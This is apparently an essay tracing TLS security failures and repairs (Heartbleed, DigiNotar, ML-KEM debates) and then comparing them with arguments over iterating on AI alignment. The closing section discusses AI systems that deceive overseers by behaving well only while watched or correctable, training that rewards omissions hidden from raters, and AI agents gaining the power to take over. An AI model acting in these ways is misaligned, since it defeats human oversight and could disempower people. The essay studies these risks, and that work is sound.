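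The attacker cannot read anything, but the mistake can still do damage. If Alice and Bob store backups for each other, Alice might ask whether Bob has a copy of a file before deleting her own. She would receive her own answer, "yes", and delete what might be the only copy.

The proofs did not cover this attack because they applied only if exactly one client and one server knew each pre-shared key and the two never swapped roles. Under those conditions, any server with the key must be Bob. The standard did not forbid Alice from using the key in both roles, so the theorem was correct but did not apply to her. In 2022 the IETF advised administrators to keep the roles fixed and published a method for deriving a separate key tied to both machines' identities. Web browsers do not use external pre-shared keys, so Selfie never threatened ordinary browsing.

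The ALPACA attack of 2021 exploited a different limit of TLS. A certificate proves a server's name but not which service it provides. If a company's website and file server have certificates valid for the same name, an attacker on the network can redirect a browser from one to the other. The handshake succeeds in any version of TLS, and the file server may then misinterpret the browser's request in a way that exposes a login cookie. An existing extension prevents this if the browser uses it to name the service it expects and the server rejects a mismatch.

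Bugs in libraries have been more dangerous than either attack. In 2020 researchers found that wolfSSL's TLS 1.3 client could accept a server that skipped the messages proving its identity, so an attacker on the network could impersonate any website to it. This was the same kind of mistake that had made FREAK possible. That year the maintainers of GnuTLS fixed a bug in how servers encrypted session tickets. Until a server first changed its ticket key, it used one that an attacker could predict, which let the attacker impersonate the server in TLS 1.3. Both projects released fixes that required no change to the standard, but devices running the old code remained vulnerable until somebody updated them.

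### Deciding which changes need a proof

A proof about TLS 1.3 may stop applying when somebody adds a feature. In 2024 the working group set up the Formal Analysis Triage Team (FATT), a panel of volunteers with experience of protocol proofs. When the group adopts a draft that changes TLS 1.3, its chairs can ask the panel whether the change needs new analysis and what kind. The panel only advises, and somebody else has to volunteer to do the analysis.

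In June 2026, Sardar (2026) complained in the mailing-list thread *FATT Chance* that this process had not worked as intended. He had to write his own document arguing that a draft deserved the panel's attention, and then explain what an analysis would reveal before anyone had done it. He thought answering such questions was the panel's job.

Sardar and his co-authors had also found a potentially harmful flaw in a proposed use of TLS. Remote attestation lets a computer prove which software it is running, and some developers had built it into the handshake. A vendor acknowledged the problem and issued a security advisory. The researchers proposed finishing the handshake first and then carrying out the attestation over the protected connection. As with the client authentication proposed for draft 11, the danger came from an addition to a protocol that researchers had already analysed.

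### The dispute over ML-KEM

The draft that Sardar wanted the panel to examine concerned quantum computers. A large one could solve the Diffie–Hellman problem quickly, although nobody has built such a machine. ML-KEM, an algorithm standardised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), relies on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, which cryptographers expect to remain hard for quantum computers. It is a key encapsulation mechanism, or KEM, and TLS 1.3 uses it as follows:

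1. The browser creates a fresh pair of keys and sends the public one in its ClientHello.
2. The server uses the public key to generate a secret and a ciphertext that contains it, and sends the ciphertext back.
3. The browser recovers the secret with its private key.

This resembles RSA key transport, but the browser makes a new pair of keys for each connection, so the method can provide forward secrecy.

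Most browsers use ML-KEM in a hybrid, which runs it alongside an elliptic-curve Diffie–Hellman exchange. The two sides join the resulting secrets end to end and feed them into the key schedule where the Diffie–Hellman secret used to go:

handshake secret = Extract(early secret\*, ML-KEM secret ‖ Diffie–Hellman secret)

An attacker who can solve only one of the two problems still lacks part of the input. The IESG, the steering group that approves IETF standards, gives this as the purpose of the design in its approval notice, *Hybrid key exchange in TLS 1.3*. In August 2026, the IETF published three such hybrids as a proposed standard in Kwiatkowski and Stebila (2026), *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3*.

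The argument was about a second document, by Deirdre Connolly, which specifies how to use ML-KEM alone. The working group adopted it in April 2025. Daniel Bernstein, one of the researchers who had broken RC4 in TLS, then filed a series of appeals. A first consultation on publishing the document ended in December 2025 without consensus.

In *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3*, Connolly (2026) justifies a standalone option by citing simplicity, smaller messages or less computation, and regulations that call for it. Dukhovni (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, argues that publication would not endorse the option but would give people who had decided to use ML-KEM alone a stable description of how to do it, so that their software would work together.

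Opponents replied that the hybrid was already available and safer. A participant in the *WG Last Call* that closed in February 2026 accepted that ML-KEM was probably secure but considered it bad risk management to depend on "probably" when a second layer was available. Andrew Lee called the standalone version a "single-lock option". Dropping the elliptic curve also saves little space, because in the most common hybrid the browser sends 1,184 bytes for ML-KEM and only 32 for the curve. Some of the hostility was towards the NSA, which opponents suspected of pushing the draft, and the Extended Random affair had given them reason to.

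Nadim Kobeissi then analysed both versions with ProVerif. He found that TLS 1.3 is secure with a sound KEM in place of Diffie–Hellman, and that the hybrid stays secure unless both components fail. He also found that an attacker who breaks the key exchange can defeat the handshake's authentication as well as read the data. A participant whom Sardar quotes objected that a quantum computer would break the Diffie–Hellman half anyway, leaving the hybrid as dependent on ML-KEM as the standalone version. Sardar answered that it was still unclear how much such a machine could break. Until one exists, the Diffie–Hellman half also protects against someone breaking ML-KEM with an ordinary computer.

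Sardar hoped that the proof would end the argument, but it showed only what follows if ML-KEM is secure, which neither side had disputed. The two sides disagreed about how far to trust the security of ML-KEM, and about whether publishing an option encourages people to use it.

In July 2026, after a third consultation, the chairs found rough consensus to go ahead. The IESG's *Last Call* (2026) invited final comments by 13 August. In September the document was still a draft. It was to be informational only, and the official list of key-exchange methods would mark all its options "N", meaning that the IETF has made no statement about their suitability. Connolly (2026) pointed out in *FATT Chance* that every version of the draft had carried this mark. The hybrids originally had it too, because the group could not agree which to recommend. According to the IESG's *Post-quantum hybrid ECDHE-MLKEM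 Key Agreement for TLSv1.3*, the steering group sent that document through approval a second time solely to mark one hybrid as recommended. Both sides therefore got part of what they wanted, a specification for those who need ML-KEM alone and official advice that favours a hybrid.

### New mathematics from AI models

In November 2026 Anthropic shared new results about lattices with a group of cryptographers. The most important was a quantum algorithm for the type of problem ML-KEM depends on. ML-KEM uses lattices with a special algebraic structure, which makes it efficient. The new algorithm exploits that structure, which the best earlier attacks had ignored.

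The result does not break ML-KEM. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the algorithm gains its advantage only when a number called the degree is extremely large, and in ML-KEM the degree is 256. The CIRG, a group of cryptographers who review such incidents, estimates in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that an attack on even the weakest version would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations on a quantum computer. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are already impractical. But the group expects others to improve the algorithm. It advises organisations to continue moving to the new standards, consider hybrids, and build systems in which they can replace a cryptographic algorithm quickly.

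Days later, on 2 December, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive American government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, meaning algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. According to *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026), AI companies had told the government about discoveries that affected some cryptographic systems in current use. The NSA's advice included listing every public-key algorithm in use, dealing with equipment that nobody can update, and moving TLS services to TLS 1.3 with approved settings.

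Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, linked the advice to the lattice papers. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had independently found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. The companies said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, were unrelated to the lattice papers and posed no immediate threat to the public. The NSA's announcement had referred to these weaknesses.

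The companies did not name the algorithms, describe their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries, and they restricted access to the findings, so outside cryptographers cannot yet judge how serious the weaknesses are. The companies were also strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop such attacks. They seem to take the weaknesses seriously, since they brought forward the migration of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027. In June, the American government had already moved its main deadline from 2035 to 2030, and Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, instructed federal agencies to carry this out. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that eight technology companies also urged organisations to migrate as soon as possible on the day of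 the NSA's announcement.

### Why the proofs could not rule this out

A computational proof about TLS 1.3 sets an upper limit on an attacker's advantage, which is how much better the attacker does than by guessing. In simplified form, leaving out factors for the number of connections, the limit is a sum:

advantage against TLS ≤ advantage against the signature + advantage against the key exchange + advantage against the key derivation + advantage against the record encryption

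The proof shows that the protocol adds no weakness beyond those of its components. A much better attack on one component could still make the limit useless without making the proof wrong, because the proof does not establish that any term on the right is small. Further analysis of the TLS 1.3 handshake could not have revealed the weaknesses that the two companies reported.

In a hybrid key exchange, the key-exchange term of the sum is roughly the smaller of an attacker's advantages against the two components. A discovery that weakens one component therefore does little harm while the other holds, and designers do not have to know in advance which will fail.

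Negotiation lets engineers replace a component without replacing the protocol, so they could introduce the hybrids just by assigning them new numbers. According to Ryan, most web servers and browsers supported ML-KEM by December 2026. When Chrome switched on a hybrid by default in 2024, some servers with faulty software failed because the longer ClientHello no longer fitted into a single network packet.

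Negotiation protects a connection only if both sides support a stronger method, and export ciphers showed the danger of leaving the weaker choice switched on. An attacker cannot delete the hybrids from a TLS 1.3 browser's list of methods without breaking the server's signature. But Ryan notes that protocols use post-quantum signature schemes much less than ML-KEM, because engineers gave priority to protecting encrypted data. A website can therefore have a post-quantum key exchange and still prove its identity with an older algorithm. Since the companies have not named the algorithms at risk, the working group cannot prohibit them individually, and operators can only follow the general advice to replace older public-key algorithms wherever they find them.

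## Which TLS failures could be repaired and which could not

Engineers could repair nearly every known TLS flaw for future connections, but they could not undo leaks that had already happened. In 2011 attackers used a forged certificate to intercept traffic from roughly 300,000 network addresses, almost all in Iran, and no later repair could make the victims' email private again. After the Heartbleed bug of 2014, most operators patched their servers, but few replaced the keys that the bug might have exposed.

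### Five conditions for recovery

A failure of a system like TLS is recoverable if it meets five conditions:

1. Someone on the defending side notices it.
2. The harm is bounded.
3. People can install a replacement for whatever failed.
4. The defenders keep control of the repair, so the attacker cannot block or corrupt it.
5. The repair arrives before the harm becomes intolerable.

Defenders learned of most TLS flaws because researchers looked for them and published what they found. A researcher who broke TLS could build a career on the result, and usually warned software makers before publishing. Defenders therefore had skilled people attacking TLS who wanted its flaws fixed.

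The harm from a single attack was usually small. BEAST, CRIME and POODLE each stole one user's cookie, and the attacker had to watch the victim's network traffic and run a script in the victim's browser. Bleichenbacher's attack decrypted one connection at a time. But a bug in OpenSSL or a break-in at one certificate authority can expose a large part of the web at once, because many sites depend on them.

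Replacements were easy to install in browsers, which update themselves every few weeks. Version negotiation let browsers and servers adopt a new version at different times, though it also made downgrade attacks possible. An operator whose private key leaks can also generate another and get a certificate for it. Certificates expire too, and their maximum lifetime will fall to 47 days in March 2029 (Ristić, 2026, *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates*), which will limit how long a stolen key is useful. The main exceptions were devices that nobody could update, such as the discontinued Cisco products that remained vulnerable to Bleichenbacher's attack.

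Attackers almost never gained control of the repair. An attacker who steals a cookie cannot stop Google from releasing a new version of Chrome. Browser makers also sign their updates with separate keys, so an attacker cannot forge an update just by breaking the TLS connection that delivers it. Other fallbacks did not depend on the part that had failed. Record splitting protected old versions of TLS from BEAST, operators could switch to another cipher, and a bank could reverse a fraudulent transfer.

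### How long the repairs took

It is harder to judge whether repairs arrived in time. The table gives dates for five flaws. An attack counts as practical if it was published and could recover real secrets from TLS, although the first such attack on RC4 was still very slow. The dates of the warnings about compression, RC4 and export keys come from Stebila.

| Flaw | First warning | Practical attack | Change to the standard | End of common use | Years from warning to attack | Years from attack to end of use |
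|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable starting values in CBC mode (chained IVs) | 1995 | 2011 | 2006 | 2021 | 16 | 10 |
| Padding oracles in CBC mode | 2002 | 2003 | 2006, 2018 | About 2018 | 1 | About 15 |
| Compression in TLS | 2002 | 2012 | 2018 | 2012 | 10 | Under 1 |
| RC4 | 2000 | 2013 | 2015 | 2016 | 13 | 3 |
| Export keys | 1996 | 2015 | 2006 | 2015 | 19 | Under 1 |

Some of these dates are matters of judgement. The date for the compression warning is that of Kelsey's full paper, not the earlier mailing-list message. TLS 1.1 changed the advice to programmers about padding oracles in 2006, but only TLS 1.3 removed CBC mode, and about 10 per cent of connections still used the vulnerable construction in 2018. For compression and export keys, the date given for the end of common use is the year browsers stopped accepting them, though some servers kept them longer.

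The predictable starting values have the longest history of these failures. In 1995 the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway warned the designers of IPsec that an attacker must not be able to predict the starting value in CBC mode. TLS 1.0 still used predictable values when it appeared in 1999. TLS 1.1 corrected this in 2006, but most servers had not adopted it by 2011, so the BEAST attack still worked. The IETF formally retired TLS 1.0 in 2021, 26 years after Rogaway's warning.

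Most browsers had record splitting within months of the BEAST attack, so users were not in danger for all of that time, and the temporary fix mattered more to them than the new standard. Browser changes also mattered more than the standard for export keys. The IETF had dropped these short keys nine years before anyone published a practical attack, but users were not protected until browsers refused to accept them.

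In four of the five cases, defenders had a decade or more between the warning and the first practical attack, and they mostly did not use it. Meyer and Schwenk concluded from BEAST that purely theoretical vulnerabilities can become practical. Once researchers had demonstrated an attack, software makers often acted within months. The repairs therefore arrived in time partly because attacks, or at least the published ones, took so long to develop.

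### Heartbleed

Heartbleed was a bug in OpenSSL's code for the Heartbeat extension, which lets one side of a connection check that the other is still responding. The extension was mainly useful for DTLS, and ordinary websites did not need it. OpenSSL added it in March 2012 and enabled it by default.

A heartbeat request contains some data and a two-byte field that gives its length. The receiver copies the data into its reply. OpenSSL relied on the stated length without checking how much data had arrived. An attacker could send a single byte and give its length as 65,535. The server would then return that byte and the next 65,534 bytes in its memory, which might contain other users' passwords, their login cookies or the server's private key. The attacker could repeat the request indefinitely, and OpenSSL did not log it. The repair was a short check that discards a request if the stated length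 is too large.

Neel Mehta of Google found the Heartbleed bug on 21 March 2014, and the security company Codenomicon found it independently on 2 April. OpenSSL's programmers released a corrected version on 7 April. *The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, estimates that between 24 and 55 per cent of HTTPS sites among the million most popular had been vulnerable, including at least 44 of the top 100.

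At first it was unclear whether an attacker could obtain private keys. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, received an early private warning. *The Heartbleed Aftermath* describes how the company attacked its own test server and found no trace of the key in the memory it returned. Cloudflare then set up a vulnerable website and challenged the public to steal its key. Netcraft's *Revoke the time is nigh* reports that the challenge quickly proved the theft was possible.

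Criminals also used Heartbleed to steal 28 bitcoins, then worth about $6,500, from 12 customers of the exchange BTCJam, which refunded them. The Canada Revenue Agency announced that somebody had used the bug to take the social insurance numbers of about 900 taxpayers. The agency could not make those numbers secret again.

Popular sites patched quickly. All but five of the top 100 were safe within a day, and the rest within two days. Among the top million, the share of HTTPS sites still vulnerable fell from about 11 per cent after two days to 3 per cent after two months. To test whether a reminder would help, Durumeric and colleagues emailed about half of the network operators they could identify as responsible for vulnerable machines. After eight days, 39.5 per cent of those emailed had begun to patch, compared with 26.8 per cent of the others. They left out printers, firewalls and similar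 devices, which made up 56 per cent of the vulnerable machines, because administrators probably had no way to patch many of them.

A patch stops further leaks but does not make a stolen key useless. For that, an operator has to generate a new key, get a new certificate for it and have the certificate authority revoke the old one, which tells browsers to stop trusting it. Durumeric and colleagues followed the sites that were still vulnerable two days after the announcement. Their percentages imply that out of every 1,000 such sites, within a month:

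- about 730 installed the patch
- about 100 replaced their certificate
- about 87 replaced it and also changed the private key
- about 19 replaced it and revoked the old one.

These were the slower operators, since the most careful ones had already acted, but the gap between patching and replacing keys is too large for that to explain. Netcraft's *Keys left unchanged in many Heartbleed replacement certificates* counted more than 30,000 certificates that operators had revoked and reissued with the same private key, which gave them no protection.

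Operators replaced certificates more slowly after Heartbleed than after a 2008 bug in Debian's version of OpenSSL, which had made keys easy to guess. Durumeric and colleagues' explanation is that operators knew their keys were bad after the Debian bug, while after Heartbleed nobody could tell whether a particular key had leaked. This uncertainty seems to have made operators less willing to replace their certificates.

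### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, so anyone who controlled its systems could impersonate other organisations' websites without breaking TLS. *Black Tulip* (2012), by Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues at the security company Fox-IT, reconstructs how an intruder did so. The intruder reached DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the machines that issued certificates on 1 July, and issued the first forged certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar discovered the forgeries nine days later, when its staff repaired an automatic test that had stopped working. It revoked the certificates it knew about and believed it had contained the problem, but it had missed one that was valid for any address ending in google.com.

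From 4 August, attackers used this certificate on a large scale. They probably planted false entries in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into network addresses, so that people looking for Google reached the attackers' machines. Many browsers checked the certificate with DigiNotar's server, which reported that it was still valid. These checks came from 298,140 network addresses, 95 per cent of them in Iran. Most of the others that Fox-IT examined belonged to services that hide a user's location. The number of people affected is uncertain because people can share an address or use several.

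Chrome exposed the attack because it compared certificates for Google's own sites with a built-in list, even when a trusted authority had issued them. On 28 August an Iranian user reported Chrome's warning on a Google support forum. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day, and an update for desktop versions of Firefox was available on 30 August (Nightingale, 2011).

Defenders came closest to losing control of a repair in the DigiNotar breach. The intruder had full administrative rights on the servers that issued certificates and had tampered with the logs stored on them. Fox-IT identified 531 forged certificates but could not rule out others, so DigiNotar could not revoke every forgery individually. Browser makers, whose systems the intruder did not control, could still stop trusting DigiNotar altogether.

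That repair also did damage. The Dutch government used DigiNotar's certificates for its services. According to Laurie's *Certificate Transparency*, when browsers stopped trusting the certificates, people in the Netherlands could not buy or sell cars, and companies could not clear customs electronically. DigiNotar went bankrupt on 20 September.

The attackers could have read the victims' email and, with a stolen password or login cookie, their documents and stored locations. They could also have used access to the email to reset the victims' passwords on other services. Fox-IT found several traces pointing to a perpetrator in Iran. If the attackers were looking for opponents of the government, removing DigiNotar from browsers did not help anyone they had already identified.

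### Public logs of certificates

DigiNotar had known about the break-in for more than a month before Google learned of the forged certificate. Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency so that the owner of a website would not depend on a certificate authority for such news. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, published the first specification. The system works as follows:

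1. The certificate authority submits each new certificate to public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed promise to add the certificate within a set time.
3. The website presents these promises along with its certificate, and the browser refuses the connection if they are missing.
4. The website's owner, or a service acting for it, searches the logs for certificates that it did not request.

Users do not have to trust a log's operator, because each log is a tree of hashes. The operator hashes every certificate, then hashes the results in pairs, and keeps pairing and hashing until one value, the root, remains. Changing any certificate would change the root. To prove that a certificate is in the log, the operator supplies one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree, and anyone can then recompute the root. This takes three hashes for a log of eight certificates and about 30 for a log of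 a billion. A similar proof shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's. Observers still have to compare roots, in case the operator shows different logs to different people.

APNIC's *Certificate Transparency to the rescue* (2017) reports that the logs revealed in 2015 that Symantec had issued certificates for Google's domains without permission. An investigation then found thousands of other improper certificates. In October 2026 the logs revealed 32 unauthorised certificates after attackers hijacked the DNS of Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa, according to CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates*. An attacker who controls a website's DNS entries can pass the test certificate authorities use to check who owns it.

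Logging does not prevent a forgery, and it helps only if somebody checks the logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a certificate authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public DNS service, without Cloudflare's permission. Cloudflare runs a service that searches the logs for its customers, but it did not send alerts about certificates for IP addresses, and Cloudflare learned of these certificates from outsiders. In *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Cloudflare says it found no evidence of abuse but calls the detection lucky. Most DNS software does not require certificates to be logged, so Fina could have left these out of the logs.

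A more basic mistake came to light in October 2026. The certificate authority eMudhra had eight certificates that could be used to vouch for any website. Each private key should have been a random number of up to 116 digits, but the eight keys ranged from 4 to 237. An attacker could find each one by computing the public key for 1, 2, 3 and so on until one matched. *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds* (Helme, 2026) reports recovering all eight.

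Browser makers reacted quickly. Geller (2026), in *Weak encryption certificates could have let hackers easily spoof websites*, reported on 21 October that the major browsers had blocked the certificates, and Apple had begun sending a block to its devices on 19 October, without a software update. Other software was slower to repair. Tsai (2026), in *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise*, quotes Apple's warning that some command-line tools on its computers ignore the block. He also quotes the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, who expected a clean-up "bigger than Heartbleed" because many devices and programs have their own lists of trusted authorities.

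### Why recorded traffic stays exposed

A repair changes how a server behaves from then on. It has no effect on copies of earlier traffic that somebody has already made. Whether those copies remain safe depends on what an attacker needs to decrypt them:

| What the attacker needs | Example | Does repairing the server protect old recordings? |
|---|---|---|
| Replies from a faulty server | Bleichenbacher's attack, DROWN | Yes, unless the attacker has already decrypted them |
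| The server's private key | Heartbleed, if the connection used RSA key transport | No, if the attacker already has the key |
| Enough computing power to break the key exchange | Diffie–Hellman with short primes | No |
| Many encrypted copies of the same secret | RC4 | No |

Heartbleed gave operators a strong reason to adopt forward secrecy, but Durumeric and colleagues found that only 44 per cent of the connections they observed in May 2014 used it, and the figure hardly changed over the following months. Forward secrecy also does not help if someone breaks the key exchange itself.

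The damage depends on how long the data has to stay secret. A stolen login cookie may be useless by the next day, but a medical record or the name of a journalist's source can be sensitive for decades. The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the number of years needed to replace the encryption, and z the number of years until someone can break the old encryption. Some data will be exposed too early if

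x + y > z

Suppose a hospital needs five years to adopt encryption that resists quantum computers, and its records have to stay private for 30 years. The last records it sends under the old encryption must stay secret until 35 years from now. If a large enough quantum computer exists in 20 years, anyone who saved the encrypted traffic can read those records 15 years too soon, even if the hospital finished its repair on schedule, 15 years before the machine existed.

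The same reasoning could apply to the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026. If these affect key exchange, replacing the algorithms will protect only later connections.

### Attacks that nobody reported

The public record of TLS attacks is a biased sample, because it contains only those that defenders learned about. Researchers publish their attacks, while criminals and intelligence agencies gain by keeping theirs secret. Stebila's list has more than thirty entries, but it would look the same whether those were half of all the attacks that anyone had developed or a tenth.

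Heartbleed shows how hard it is to check whether attackers exploited a bug before it was disclosed. Durumeric and colleagues searched stored network traffic and found no attempt to exploit Heartbleed before the announcement. The first attempt came about 21 hours afterwards, and almost 700 sources had tried by the end of the month. But their longest archive, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, covered only about five of the 25 months in which the bug was present and undisclosed. The search is good evidence against widespread scanning in the months it covered, but it could easily have missed an attacker who chose a few targets on other networks.

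Defenders discovered the DigiNotar attack because the attackers impersonated Google, whose certificates Chrome happened to check more carefully. Fox-IT found that someone had also asked DigiNotar's server about serial numbers that matched no known certificate, and it considered it plausible that other forgeries had been used in smaller attacks. An eavesdropper who records traffic and decrypts it later is even harder to detect, because the victims' computers and the server never receive anything unusual.

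When several researchers find the same flaw independently, attackers at a well-funded agency could probably find it too. Google and Codenomicon found Heartbleed within two weeks of each other, and at least three researchers separately noticed the danger of predictable starting values in SSH or TLS.

The record of published attacks can also make the danger look greater than it was. Many were demonstrations that took substantial resources, and "Lucky Thirteen" did not consider its attack a threat to ordinary users in its original form. Large thefts are hard to hide because people check their bank accounts, so the growth of online commerce is good evidence that criminals were not breaking TLS on a large scale. It is much weaker evidence against widespread spying, since people may never notice that someone has read their email.

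### A protocol that recovered and users who did not

Whether a failure was recoverable depends on whether the protocol or its users have to recover. TLS recovers if the next connection is safe, but a user recovers only if they end up roughly where they were before the attack. BTCJam's customers recovered because they got their money back. The Canadian taxpayers permanently lost control of their personal data, and the Iranian users may have lost much more. Judging only by whether the protocol survived would count all three cases as successes.

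The harm to these people did not stop the repairs. Each known failure seriously hurt only a small share of TLS users, and rarely the programmers who had to fix it. Those programmers still had working computers, other ways to communicate and time to prepare a new version.

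## 2017 to 2026: the dispute over iterating on AI alignment

Writers on both sides of the alignment debate agree that developers can learn from AI systems that fail harmlessly, but disagree about whether those lessons will be enough for the first system that could do irreversible harm. Several argue from computer security in general, but none from TLS. Their examples are password files, memory bugs, internet routing, space probes and aircraft, so TLS is a test that none of them chose to suit their case.

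### The case for a security mindset

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He made the security argument in a 2017 fictional dialogue for MIRI, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*. In it, a security professional named Coral explains to a philanthropist named Amber why making software secure is harder than making it reliable.

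Coral imagines a program that accepts 1,000 bytes of input. It has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰, and perhaps 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. A random input has about one chance in 10²³⁰⁰ of being one of these, so accidents will never reveal the flaw. An attacker who understands the program may find one in an afternoon. Coral adds that the search matters more than the attacker's hostility, because any process that selects strongly for particular outcomes can push a system into states its designers never imagined.

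Amber then suggests protecting a file of passwords by keeping it in a special part of the disk, or by encrypting it and hiding the key somewhere else. Coral asks why she doesn't use seven keys in seven places. The seven defences would not be independent, because an attacker who can read the whole disk gets every key at once. A better design stores only a one-way hash of each password. The computer hashes whatever the user types and compares the result with the stored hash, so it never needs to store the password itself, and a thief who copies the file still cannot log in.

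Yudkowsky calls Amber's approach of imagining attacks and blocking them ordinary paranoia. The deeper skill is to find the assumptions on which a system's safety depends and remove as many as possible. An ordinary programmer who sees a crash asks whether an attacker could use it to steal anything, but a security expert with this skill fixes it regardless, because it shows that the program does not work as its designers believed. The designers of TLS 1.1 reasoned like the ordinary programmer when they left a small timing difference in place because they thought nobody could exploit it.

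The dialogue applies this to AI. Yudkowsky recalls telling somebody that an AI system might improve itself dangerously fast overnight, which the other person thought unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that a safe design should not depend on that guess, and that the system should suspend itself after a set amount of improvement until a programmer approves the changes.

His distinction fits the history of TLS well, although he does not mention TLS. Telling programmers to hide padding errors was a defence of Amber's kind, and removing RSA key transport was one of Coral's. But the password example depends on an existing invention, a way to check a password without storing it. The dialogue contains no comparable invention for alignment, and Coral admits to having no reliable way to teach people to find one.

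### Whether the system is "thinking back"

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of catastrophe at about 5 per cent, rejected the comparison with security in 2023. He argued that most fields do not need a security mindset and that raising a child was a closer parallel to training an AI system. In an online exchange, a critic proposed that security differs from ordinary software engineering in whether the system is "thinking back". Pope accepted that test but said that AI training does not meet it, because training is a mathematical process that adjusts the numbers inside a model to improve its score on some measure, and it involves no opponent trying to outwit anybody.

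Pope agreed that a misaligned AI system would reason against its developers, who would then need a security mindset. He thought alignment research should prevent that situation by training models to do what people mean instead of exploiting gaps in their instructions. He believed the field had made enormous progress on this. A model first trained on a vast amount of text tends to interpret a few examples of good behaviour roughly as a person would.

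The critic conceded that training is neutral but pointed out that it is still a search for any program that scores well on the developers' data and measure of success. The critic thought that most choices of data and measure would produce a misaligned system, and that developers therefore need a security mindset when they make those choices, before training starts. By the end of the exchange, the two disagreed mainly about how often ordinary choices lead to a misaligned system.

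Pope's reply weakens the comparison with security but does not refute it. Coral had already said that the danger comes from the search and not from malice, and training is a very powerful search. But training selects for good scores, while the people who attacked TLS were looking for ways to break it. A flaw in a protocol will attract someone who wants to exploit it, but one in a training measure causes harm only if exploiting it raises the score or the resulting model has goals of its own.

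Pope also noted that success and failure are clear in computer security, since an attacker either reads the secret or does not. Alignment researchers often cannot agree whether an experiment has exposed a real fault. He meant this as a reason to distrust people who claim expertise in breaking AI systems, but it also makes it harder to repair those systems by trial and error.

### Problems that nobody notices

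John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, had asked in 2022 when trial and error would fail. Engineers usually succeed by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and trying again. Wentworth argued that if this works for alignment, humanity will probably survive anyway, so people who want to reduce the danger should concentrate on cases where it does not.

Two such cases were already familiar. AI systems might become powerful too quickly for anyone to make a second attempt, or a system with bad goals might behave well for as long as people can correct it. Wentworth emphasised a simpler mechanism: people cannot fix a problem they have not noticed. This can happen even if AI systems gain power slowly and do not deceive anyone.

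He was particularly worried about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Suppose the raters judge financial reports and can spot mistakes in arithmetic but not missing debts. Training removes the arithmetic mistakes but not the omissions, and it encourages omissions that please the raters by making a company look healthier. Each round of correction makes the reports look more reliable, but the remaining faults are ones the raters cannot see.

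Wentworth argues that research would matter most for faults that observers cannot see, but his argument does not establish how likely those faults are. Someone who expects most faults to be visible can therefore accept his reasoning and still be optimistic. The argument does show that a falling number of observed faults is weak evidence of safety if the correction process acts only on what observers can see.

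### What counts as a first critical try

The phrase "first critical try" comes from MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism that Yudkowsky published in June 2022. He argued that alignment researchers would not have as many attempts as they needed, though scientists normally do, and that they were not on course to succeed without them. He did not claim that alignment was impossible in principle.

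Paul Christiano, who had previously led alignment research at OpenAI, responded the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). He accepted that there would be a first critical try, but accused Yudkowsky of often moving from this to a different claim, that experiments and failures beforehand can teach nothing about alignment. Christiano expected them to teach a lot. Researchers can build small models of alignment failures, test methods for understanding what happens inside a model, and study deception in advance, for example by investigating when a model starts to behave better because it detects that somebody is watching.

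Although Christiano disagreed with Yudkowsky, he did not support simply patching faults as they appear. He thought companies could probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so commercial failure would not force them to solve it in time. TLS was different, because a browser maker whose product leaked passwords had an obvious problem. Christiano thought the lack of such pressure made the institutional problem vastly harder, though not the scientific one. He also wanted a clearer plan in advance in case the alignment problem turned out to be severe and emerged quickly.

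The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to define the idea more precisely in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024). He ties it to a decisive strategic advantage, which an AI system has if it could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. The first critical try comes when AI systems first gain such an advantage. Until then, people are safe because the systems cannot take over. Afterwards, people's safety depends on what the systems choose to do. People may not know when that point has arrived, and passing it safely once does not guarantee that the next, more powerful system will also be safe.

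Carlsmith distinguishes four forms of the advantage, which differ in how easily people could prevent AI systems from getting it:

| Form | Who could take over | Prospects for preventing it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent acting alone | Plausible, if the rest of the world stays strong enough |
| Coordination | Several agents working together | Harder, because people may rely on some agents to restrain others |
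| Short-term correlation | Many agents that seek power separately within a short time | Harder still, because stopping them from communicating is not enough |
| Long-term correlation | Many agents that seek power separately over a longer time | Easier than the short-term form, because people have time to correct each case |

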